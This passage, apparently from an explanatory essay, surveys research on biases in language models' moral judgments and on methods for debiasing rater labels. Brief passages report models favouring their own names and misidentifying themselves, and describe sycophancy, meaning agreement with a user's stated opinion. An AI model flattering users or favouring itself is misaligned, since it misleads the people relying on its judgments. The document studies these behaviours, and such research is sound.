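The study found omission bias again, and most of the models also leaned towards "no". *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, identifies GPT-4o as the exception. The third study, with 491 people, used everyday problems adapted from the Reddit forum that supplied the longer stories in ETHICS. According to 404 Media, reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Two users with the same roommate quarrel could get opposite advice because one asked whether to help and the other asked whether to stay out of it.

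### What a yes-or-no answer mixes together

Newer models do not all lean towards "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 20 moral dilemmas. Huang ran most of the models with more than one setting for how long they reason before answering, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million answers.

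An answer of "yes" combines a verdict, a word and a place on the page, because the question usually lists "yes" before "no". To separate the word from the place, Huang asked each question in two forms, "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", and printed the two options in both orders. For a given order, let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses a course of action when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. A consistent model has p₊ = p₋, so the pull of the answer format is

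b = p₊ − p₋

Here b measures a model's response to a question format and is separate from the bias that raters share. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had b = −0.91 when "yes" came first and, by Huang's figures, −0.49 when "no" did. The average of these values, −0.70, measures the model's tendency to answer "no", and half their difference, −0.21, measures its tendency to choose the option printed last. A model with no opinion on the dilemma and a b of −0.91 would answer "no" about 95% of the time, whether asked if it approves or if it opposes.

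A third bias appeared when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, had almost no gap on yes-or-no questions (−0.08), but with neutral labels it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approval or opposition. A bias against the word "yes" may have offset this lean in its yes-or-no answers. Sonnet 5 leaned the same way, by 0.26 and 0.32 in its two configurations. An auditor who only reversed the question would have ranked Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

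All of these pulls have most effect on close cases. Huang measured each model's opinion on a dilemma separately, as a number θ between −1 and 1, from ratings on several scales with no yes-or-no question. The model's answers then roughly follow

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where m is how far the question format shifts the opinion, and s is how gradually the model passes from "no" to "yes". If m is 0.2 and s is 0.1, a model with θ = 0 endorses the course 88% of the time in one form and 12% in the other. With θ = 0.8, it endorses it more than 99% of the time in both. A model may therefore look unbiased only because the test contained few dilemmas on which it was undecided. Gemini 3 Flash was such a case, with only three dilemmas near its tipping point, whereas GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still hardly responded to the format.

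Reasoning before answering reduced some of the biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's gap towards zero by 0.70 and reduced Luna's bias towards affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, it removed the position bias but left the word bias. Claude Opus 5 had several biases at once without reasoning, but all of them were small when it reasoned at its maximum setting.

Huang also let the models answer in free text. Two other models classified which course each answer chose, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers. These decisions closely matched the separate ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the configurations, so most models had fairly stable judgments that the yes-or-no format distorted. The dilemmas are well known, so the models may have been trained on them. Huang kept each story's text fixed, so the experiment measures sensitivity to how the researcher asks for an answer, not to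 how the story describes the act.

This distinction affects older comparisons between models and people. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact wording, options and scales that people had seen, and checked for label and position effects only in supplementary tests. Using identical questions, the obvious way to compare models with people, can make a model's preference for a label look like a moral view.

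A change in a model's answers is not always a bias. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, tested 14 models on 27 trolley cases framed by different moral philosophies. A model that approves of pulling the lever when told to reason as a utilitarian, and disapproves when told to follow Kant, is following its instructions.

### Victims, numbers and groups

People tend to rate a person as more moral after learning that someone has wronged them, a pattern called the virtuous victim effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for this effect using a 9-point scale of moral character. Being a victim raised a person's rating by 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, which was close to the human result. The increase was 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.4 for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models did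 not reproduce a related human bias, a lower opinion of victims who had earlier consented to something close to the offence.

This does not test the identifiable-victim effect, because it does not compare a named victim with unnamed ones. It also measures opinions of the victim's character, while a rater who labels acts judges the offender. A model with the virtuous victim effect could still judge a theft equally harshly whether or not the text names the person robbed.

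Evidence on how models weigh the number of victims comes from versions of the Moral Machine, in which a model chooses which group a self-driving car should spare. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly shared people's preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in some respects. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extends the comparison on the same nine preferences to later models, including GPT-4o, o1 and versions of Claude and Gemini.

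These experiments are a poor test of scope insensitivity because the model sees both groups side by side, whereas each person in the study of drowning birds saw only one number. A model might always spare five people over one and still rate a flood that leaves 200 people homeless as just as bad as one that leaves 20,000 homeless.

Takemoto also found that the models' choices tended to be more uncompromising than people's. Part of this difference may come from comparing one respondent with a crowd. If 75 of 100 people spare the larger group and 25 do not, each person may be sure of their answer, and a model that always spares the larger group is as consistent as any one of them. The difference still matters for users, because a quarter of those who asked advisers from this crowd would get the other answer, while the model gives everyone the same one, as in the bottom row of the table for λ.

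Group favouritism is harder to test for, since a model has no nationality or age. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using four dilemmas in which the people differed in characteristics protected by discrimination law. Every model favoured some groups, but which ones depended on the model and on whether the dilemma was about protecting people or harming them. Open-source models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups. Models that copied favouritism from raters who mostly belong to the majority would probably favour the majority instead.

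A model could show a form of in-group bias by favouring itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models to associate words with themselves and with others. Some models did not know which model they were, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both claimed to be Claude 2.0. When the researchers told the models their true identity, their answers strongly favoured their own names. These word associations may not carry over to moral verdicts, but self-preference would be a problem for a chatbot that judges a dispute about its own maker.

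### Biases that match people's, exceed them or have no human counterpart

The table puts the findings that include a human comparison side by side.

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Saving more lives, and humans over pets (Takemoto) | Preferred | Preferred, often more rigidly |
| Raised opinion of a victim's character | About 0.5 points | 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| Lower opinion of victims who had consented to something related | Present | Absent |
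| Extra altruism when it requires no action (404 Media) | About 0 points | About 50 points |
| Change in answers when the question is reversed (404 Media) | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |

In *A moral Turing test*, two versions of GPT-3.5 accepted a sacrifice less readily, as people do, when someone had to carry it out with their own hands, as in the footbridge dilemma. Many people would call this response correct, so it is a shared judgment but not necessarily a shared bias.

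When a model has the same bias as people, it is hard to tell where the bias came from, because either the raters or the people who wrote the pretraining text could have supplied it. A bias larger than people's is more informative, because something in training must have strengthened it. Biases that people don't share are the hardest to attribute to the raters' moral verdicts. People's answers changed a little when Cheung and colleagues reversed the question, but they did not lean systematically towards "no", so labels that copied those answers would not teach a model a strong lean.

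Raters could still cause the models' lean towards inaction in another way. When they compare a chatbot's answers, they judge which answer is better rather than say what they would do, and they may reward caution in an adviser that they would not practise themselves. For example, a woman who would blow the whistle on her own employer might still mark down a chatbot that urges a stranger to do it. The models' lean could then come from a shared bias in the labels, even if the same raters would show little of that bias in a psychology experiment. A company may also instruct its raters to prefer cautious answers, which would give all their ratings the same lean.

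### Raters, pretraining text or training method

The formula for a chatbot after reward training has a place for each possible source of a bias:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (r(y) − r(y′))/λ

The first term on the right reflects what the model learned from its pretraining text and from example answers before reward training began. The scores r reflect the raters' preferences. Dividing by λ is part of the training method, and it can turn a small preference into a large one.

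A developer with access to all the training stages could therefore separate the sources. A bias from pretraining should appear before any fine-tuning. A bias from the raters should appear first in the labels, then as a difference in the reward model's scores for answers that are otherwise alike, and it should shrink when the developer retrains on corrected labels. If the training method amplifies a bias, that bias should grow as the developer lowers λ and keeps the labels the same. In the ideal case, a plot of the log-odds against 1/λ would be a straight line whose height at 1/λ = 0 is the bias before reward training and whose slope is the bonus.

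Cheung and colleagues carried out part of such a test in their fourth study, which compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, a chatbot fine-tuned by the developer, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, and the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning models as chatbots probably causes the biases.

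This is the best evidence on the source of omission bias in models, and it counts against pretraining text as the source. However, it comes from one family of models, and a model that has only been pretrained is hard to test because it continues text and has not learned to answer questions. If many of its answers are close to random, a bias may be present but hard to detect. The result for Centaur suggests that learning from people's own choices does not produce the biases, though this evidence is weaker if few of the experiments in its data involved moral choices.

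The comparison cannot show which part of chatbot training is responsible, because it changes every part at once. Those parts may include example answers, a company's guidelines, raters' preferences and a penalty of some strength. The labels would help to separate their effects, but companies usually own the rater-level data, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out.

Language models often show another bias, sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever opinion a user has expressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing human preference data that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This makes it plausible that raters' preferences contribute to sycophancy. Researchers could test for omission bias in the same way, using pairs of answers in which one advises action and the other inaction, and checking whether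 raters choose inaction more often than the quality of the answers explains.

Huang's results make it unlikely that models' biases towards particular words and positions come from human raters. Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias towards "no", while its successor, Sonnet 5, had the largest bias towards "yes" of any model tested. A steady bias among raters would not produce opposite biases in two models from one company, although a change in the raters or their instructions might. In some models, the position bias reversed when Huang used different pairs of labels. A bias that depends on whether the options are called A and B or 1 and 2 is more likely to come from details of training.

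Framing effects are still the hardest bias to trace to raters, because a model can learn to respond to "save" and "kill" from raters, from ordinary text or from both. A developer could find the source for one dataset by having two groups of raters judge the same cases, one group reading a "save" description and the other a "kill" description, and training a separate model on each group's labels. The developer would then give both models a third, neutral description of new cases. If the models' verdicts differ, the difference must come from the labels, the descriptions that came with them or both. Training a second pair of models on the two descriptions with identical labels would show how much of the difference comes from the descriptions alone.

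## Experiments on removing a shared bias

Balancing the pool of raters helps only against biases that differ between groups, such as favouritism. If wording or order biases nearly everyone, a developer could instead hire better raters, have them think longer, show them the cases differently, combine their answers by another rule, or correct the labels and the model afterwards.

### Raters with a doctorate in ethics

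Professional philosophers seem good candidates, since many of them have spent years comparing invented cases. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested whether this training protects them from order effects in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave pairs of cases in varying order to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. Besides trolley cases, the pairs included a drunk driver who hits a tree or a girl, and a person who snatches a drowning man's life vest or fails to offer him one. In a blog post about the study, Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share of people who rated pulling the lever and pushing the man the same:

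| Group | Switch case first | Footbridge case first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialise or are competent in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to judge pulling the lever more harshly to match. The philosophers' order effects were, if anything, slightly larger than the other groups', but the differences are within chance. The other pairs of cases gave similar results.

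Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had judged the switch case first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had judged the footbridge case first. Some of them seem to have fitted the principle to the verdicts they had just given. A developer who collects principles instead of verdicts may therefore still get answers that depend on the order of the cases.

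### Fifteen seconds to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether expertise and reflection help people resist bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them with a PhD, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. These participants could not answer until 15 seconds after they had finished reading. The instructions raised the median time on the first trolley case from 49 to 98 seconds.

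Everyone rated the switch case and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was the footbridge for some participants and, for the rest, a version in which the agent pulls a lever that drops a person through a trap door into the boxcar's path.

| Case | Average when judged first | Average when judged second | Effect of order (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
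| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Trap door | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The average rating for the switch case crossed the neutral point of 4, from mildly good to mildly bad. The effects were about the same size in philosophers and the comparison group, and the sample was large enough to detect a small difference.

Participants then made two choices modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first text they read counted deaths, and 32% did when it counted people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. These effects correspond to a d of about 1.1 and 1.0, compared with an average of 0.50 in the experiments that McDonald and colleagues combined, or 0.22 after their correction for unpublished studies. A panel of only philosophers would have given the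 two texts opposite majority labels, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did.

Reflection did not reduce either effect, though it did change people's verdicts. Those who had to reflect gave both members of a trolley pair the same rating less often than those who did not (39% against 54%).

Selecting experts within philosophy did not help either. About 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise on it, but neither group was less affected by the order of the cases. Among professors who specialise in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but the result does not support hiring them to remove the bias.

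The philosophers' results also count against the suggestion that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". If that reading explained the effect, the wording should have affected people's second choice as strongly as their first. Instead, their second answers moved towards the answers people gave under the opposite description, as if the first choice had set an anchor. Experts on framing should also have known that the numbers were exact.

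### Objections to the philosopher studies

The philosopher Regina Rini doubts that the 2012 participants were doing what the study assumed. If Peter Singer were asked whether one may save a drowning child but ignore distant poverty, he would remember his answer rather than work it out, because he has written about the question for decades. Philosophers who know the trolley cases should also remember their answers, and the order of the questions should not change what they remember. Perhaps the participants were not really experts, or rushed, or had never formed an opinion, or knew that their opinions varied.

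Schwitzgebel replies that he and Cushman recruited mostly through department chairs, and that participants took a median of 40 seconds on the first case. In the 2015 study, they then asked participants directly about familiarity and the stability of their opinions. Rini answers that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable in a questionnaire. She would test philosophers who rely on particular intuitions in their work and believe those intuitions are reliable.

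Her objection matters more to philosophy than to labelling. A developer would hire ethicists in general, not the few people who have published on the trolley problem. A remembered answer also helps only when the rater has met the case before, which is rare with everyday stories. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* describes a University of Warsaw study with a similar implication. Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel followed philosophy undergraduates for three and a half years. The students' verdicts on two famous cases changed during and after the year of their ethics course, but their verdicts on a third did not. The researchers suspect that students mostly adopted the answers their teachers presented and did not acquire a general skill. Because the participants were undergraduates, the study is weaker evidence about people with long careers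 in the field.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood also object that a person who judges the switch case after the footbridge case may have learned something from the footbridge case, and learning is not a bias. They add that perception shows order effects too, yet nobody concludes that eyesight is worthless. Schwitzgebel accepts that the size of an effect matters more than its existence, and puts the usual shift at 10 to 20 percentage points. He thinks it unlikely that experts learned anything relevant from a few minutes with familiar cases. His best evidence is the question about double effect, because everyone answered it after seeing the same cases. But the 2015 study did not reproduce that result, with 59% of philosophers endorsing the doctrine in one order and 62% in the other. The learning explanation is therefore harder to dismiss than it was in 2012, although it cannot explain the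 difference between the "saved" and "die" texts on the first choice.

Schwitzgebel himself says that two studies from one pair of researchers settle little. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann widened the test to five framing effects in a preregistered experiment with moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making noises that divert it towards a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises. The wording of the claim ended with the five swimmers being saved for some participants and with the fisherman being killed for others.

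Across all five scenarios, framing affected both groups. The effect was smaller in experts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the version of the disease problem, the most familiar scenario, clearly affected experts, while both that and the shark story affected laypeople. When Schwitzgebel asked about the shark result, Wiegmann conceded that it would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests, though he would bet on it replicating. Experts may therefore resist some wordings better, but Horvath and Wiegmann warn that nobody can predict which ones by reflection alone.

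Experts may also differ from the public in ways unrelated to bias. In the 2015 study, philosophers were less willing than other academics to choose the gamble under either description. Hiring philosophers as raters would change whose values the label represents, and most of the framing effect would remain.

### Half the raters on each version

Counterbalancing means giving each version or order of a case to an equal share of raters. The combined label then no longer depends on which version the developer happened to write, but it is a midpoint between two verdicts and can be as wrong as either.

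Suppose a story concerns a doctor who moves a ventilator from one patient to another. When the text says that she "took it away from a dying man", 70% of raters condemn her. When it says that she "gave it to a woman who could recover", 40% do, although both texts mention both patients and their chances. A counterbalanced pool gives 55%, and the majority label is "wrong". In the earlier notation, the two averages are c + b₁ and c + b₂, and their midpoint is

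c + (b₁ + b₂)/2

This equals c only if the two biases are equal and opposite. The experiment shows that b₁ − b₂ is 30 points, which fits several possibilities:

| Bias of the "took away" text | Bias of the "gave" text | Unbiased share | Error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15 | −15 | 55% | 0 |
| +30 | 0 | 40% | +15 |
| 0 | −30 | 70% | −15 |

Adding more raters would not distinguish these rows. The midpoint also depends on which descriptions the developer chose to balance. If a third description says that the doctor "let it go to the patient it could help most", and 25% of its readers condemn her, the average of the three falls to 45% and the majority label becomes "not wrong".

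Choosing between orders is easier than choosing between descriptions, because a case that a rater judges first has no earlier case to influence it. A developer can therefore keep only first judgments instead of averaging the two orders. For the switch case in the 2015 study, that would give 3.2 instead of the mixed average of 3.7. However, collecting 25 judgments on each of 100 stories would take 2,500 raters if only first judgments count, compared with 25 if each rater judges every story.

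Showing each rater both descriptions is cheaper, but the philosophers' second answers moved towards their first, which would make the effect of the wording look smaller than it is.

Counterbalancing is most useful for measuring how much a label depends on the wording. A developer who stores the separate results for two wordings, such as 70% and 40%, instead of their 55% average can see that the wording matters, and can send the case to a person or leave it out.

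### Judging two acts on one screen

Some biases arise because raters have no other case to compare with the one they are judging. For example, a landlord who ignores a gas leak that endangers forty tenants may get the same rating as one who endangers four, because both are bad and raters have no obvious way to reflect the number of tenants in a single rating. Raters who see both cases together notice the difference in numbers, so joint evaluation is a natural remedy for scope insensitivity.

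Rating two acts side by side instead of separately can reverse their ranking. In *Moral preference reversals*, a study by Justin Landy, Rebekah Sager and three co-authors, people judged a direct killing to be worse than an indirect killing that saved fewer people, but only when they rated each act separately. A likely reason is that a direct killing is easy to condemn on its own, whereas the number of people saved matters more to raters when they can compare it with a smaller number.

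The ranking also depended on the task. Participants rated the acts or chose between them, and some did a matching task, in which people typically adjust one feature, such as the number saved, until two options seem equally good. Direct killing to save many people came out as the better act more often in matching than in choice or rating. How prone a person was to these reversals correlated with a questionnaire measure of faith in intuition. Landy and colleagues take the results to support the view that people construct some moral judgments on the spot, to suit the task, rather than looking up a ranking they already hold.

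If that is right, it may be a mistake to ask which method reveals people's real ranking, but a developer still has to choose one. Joint evaluation deserves more trust when it brings out a feature that clearly matters and is hard to judge alone, such as the number of tenants, and less when it exaggerates a difference or lets raters guess what the researcher is looking for. For example, raters who see the same lie told by a Swede and by a Kenyan on one screen will probably rate both the same. Those ratings are impartial, but a developer who used them to test for favouritism would underestimate how much there is in labels that raters gave one story at a time.

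In the killing dilemmas, joint evaluation gives more weight to the number of people saved, while separate evaluation gives more weight to the manner of killing. Consequentialists and their critics disagree about which matters more, so a developer who picks either method takes a side, perhaps without noticing.

Raters compare pairs of answers for a reward model, but they judge the stories in ETHICS one at a time. If both kinds of data covered these two killings, a model trained on both would receive opposite rankings of them.

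### An answer more popular than people expected

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can overturn a mistaken majority. Each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. The rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer.

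Take the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people assume that it must be the state's largest city. Suppose 65% of a crowd answer "yes". Those who say "yes" expect 80% to agree with them. Those who say "no" know that the mistake is common, and expect 71% to say "yes". The steps are:

1. Average the predictions: 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 71, or about 77% "yes".
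2. Compare this with the votes. "Yes" received 65%, which is 12 points less than people predicted, and "no" received 35%, which is 12 points more.
3. Select "no", although it lost the vote.

Suppose that 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would if it were not. People who are unsure whether it is the capital will predict a "yes" share between 65% and 90%, closer to 90% the more they believe that it is, so the average prediction must also lie between those numbers. If the true answer is "no", the actual share is 65%, below the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. If the true answer is "yes", the actual share is 90%, above the average prediction, and the rule selects "yes".

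The argument assumes that people answer honestly and understand roughly how votes would split if each answer were true. It also assumes that "yes" is more common when it is true than when it is false, though a majority may say "yes" even when it is false. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on questions with checkable answers, including state capitals, the diagnosis of skin lesions and the market price of artworks, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. They suggest using it for matters such as legal disputes and artistic merit, but none of their tests used a moral question.

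For moral labels, the rule would work best against a bias that the unaffected raters can see in others. Suppose a slanted word leads 60% of raters to condemn an act that does not deserve it, and these raters predict that 75% will condemn it. If the other 40% notice the slant and predict 65%, the average prediction is 71%. Condemnation is then less common than predicted, so the rule selects "not wrong". If they do not notice the slant and expect most people to judge as they do, they may predict only 30%. The average prediction is then 57%, and the rule selects "wrong". Luptakova and colleagues found that people see inconsistency in others more readily than in themselves, which gives some hope, but a rater who reads only one description has little reason to suspect that another exists.

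A more serious problem is that a minority that is larger than predicted may have different values and no better information. Suppose 90% of raters say it is wrong to cheat on one's taxes, but raters predicted 96% on average, perhaps because people who approve of cheating seldom admit it in company. The rule selects "not wrong" because it received 10% instead of the expected 4%. It makes sense to infer that such a minority knows something when the question is about state capitals, but the extra six points on taxes may only reflect people misjudging how many of their neighbours would cheat. The rule would then systematically favour opinions that people hide.

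A developer could test the rule on moral cases without an answer key by collecting votes and predictions under two equivalent descriptions of each case. If the rule's labels agreed across the descriptions more often than majority labels did, that would be evidence that the rule removes some of the framing effect. Agreement alone would not show that the labels were right.

### Subtracting an estimated bias

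A developer who cannot prevent a bias might estimate its size and remove it from the labels. In a simple model, a rating is the sum of the act's own score, an adjustment β for each slanted word in the description, an adjustment for the rater's general harshness, and noise. If the developer assigns descriptions at random, they can estimate β from the ratings, because the acts and the raters are alike on average across descriptions.

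The data still do not show what the unbiased rating would be. Suppose raters score an act one point more harshly when the text uses "spied on" instead of "looked through". The developer can make the ratings agree by taking a point off the "spied on" ratings, adding a point to the others, or moving both by half a point. These corrections produce three different ratings, and choosing the right one requires a standard from outside the labels.

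If a word adds the same amount to the score of every act, all three corrections rank the acts identically, because each one moves every score by the same constant. A developer who only wants to know which of two acts is worse can then correct for wording without settling the true level. That assumption is strong, since a loaded verb may affect the score of a borderline act much more than that of a murder.

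For other biases, even the size of the correction depends on an outside standard. To correct for favouritism, the developer must assume that a liar's nationality does not affect how wrong the lie is. Correcting for scope insensitivity requires deciding how much worse it is to endanger forty tenants than four.

Using an average framing effect from published studies is a poor substitute for measuring the effect directly. McDonald and colleagues estimated that framing effects vary around their average with a variance of 0.10. If the average is 0.50, subtracting it from every pair of descriptions removes about 70% of the mean squared shift. If the average is 0.22, this removes only about a third, and it introduces a bias on pairs where the real effect is near zero.

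### Training a model to answer alike

Instead of repairing the labels, a developer could train the model to give the same verdict on equivalent descriptions. One way is to add a penalty to the training rule. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "wrong" that the model assigns to two descriptions, and raters condemned the act 60% and 40% of the time, training could minimise

(p₁ − 0.6)² + (p₂ − 0.4)² + γ(p₁ − p₂)²

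where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model copies both percentages. With γ = 2, it gives 52% and 48%, and as γ grows both predictions approach 50%, the same midpoint that counterbalancing gives.

The result is worse if raters saw only the first description, as in most datasets. The middle term then disappears, and the best solution is 60% for both descriptions. The model is now consistent, but the penalty has transferred the bias in the labelled description to one that didn't have it.

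Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, try to make models consistent without retraining them. They built a set of 24,070 scenarios, of which 1,156 are moral dilemmas and the rest concern medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote the scenarios or options by highlighting particular values, stressing short-term or long-term consequences, or describing the options more vividly. Each rewrite was meant to push a model away from its answer to the original text. They counted "flips", cases in which the answer changed.

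Highlighting values made the small open model Llama-3.1-8B flip its judgment 39.9% of the time. Ordinary paraphrases, which were not meant to change the answer, made it flip 18.0% of the time, so some of the flips are due to instability. Vivid descriptions caused no more flips than paraphrases (17.4% against 18.5%). Telling the models to judge objectively, the nearest equivalent of asking philosophers to reflect, raised the overall flip rate above 50% in all three models tested. Those are small models from 2023 to 2024, however. In Huang's tests of newer models, reasoning before answering often reduced biases caused by question format.

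The method that Hwang and colleagues propose, VALIGN, changes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers h that the model computes as it reads the text. It works in three steps:

1. A standing instruction tells the model to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to let its core values guide it.
2. The researchers ask the model which values it bases its decisions on, record the direction of its internal state, and add a multiple of that direction to h whenever it makes a decision.
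3. They compare the internal states for plain and reworded texts, find the four directions in which rewording for time or vividness changes them most, and remove those components from h.

VALIGN cut the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral-7B. Without the removal step, Llama flipped on 45.6% of the texts that stressed short- or long-term consequences, compared with 30.2% for the unmodified model.

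Some of these flips may not be errors. One of the paper's examples changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate". The second version omits that the post is harmful, so a different verdict could be reasonable. A model could also flip less because it is less sensitive to the text, so a developer would need to check that its verdict still changes when the facts change.

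The experiment also treats the answer to the plain text as the reference. If a bias in the labels has already affected that answer, a model whose answer never flips will repeat that bias under every description. Steering a model towards its own stated values does not provide an outside standard either, because the model may have learned those values from the same raters.
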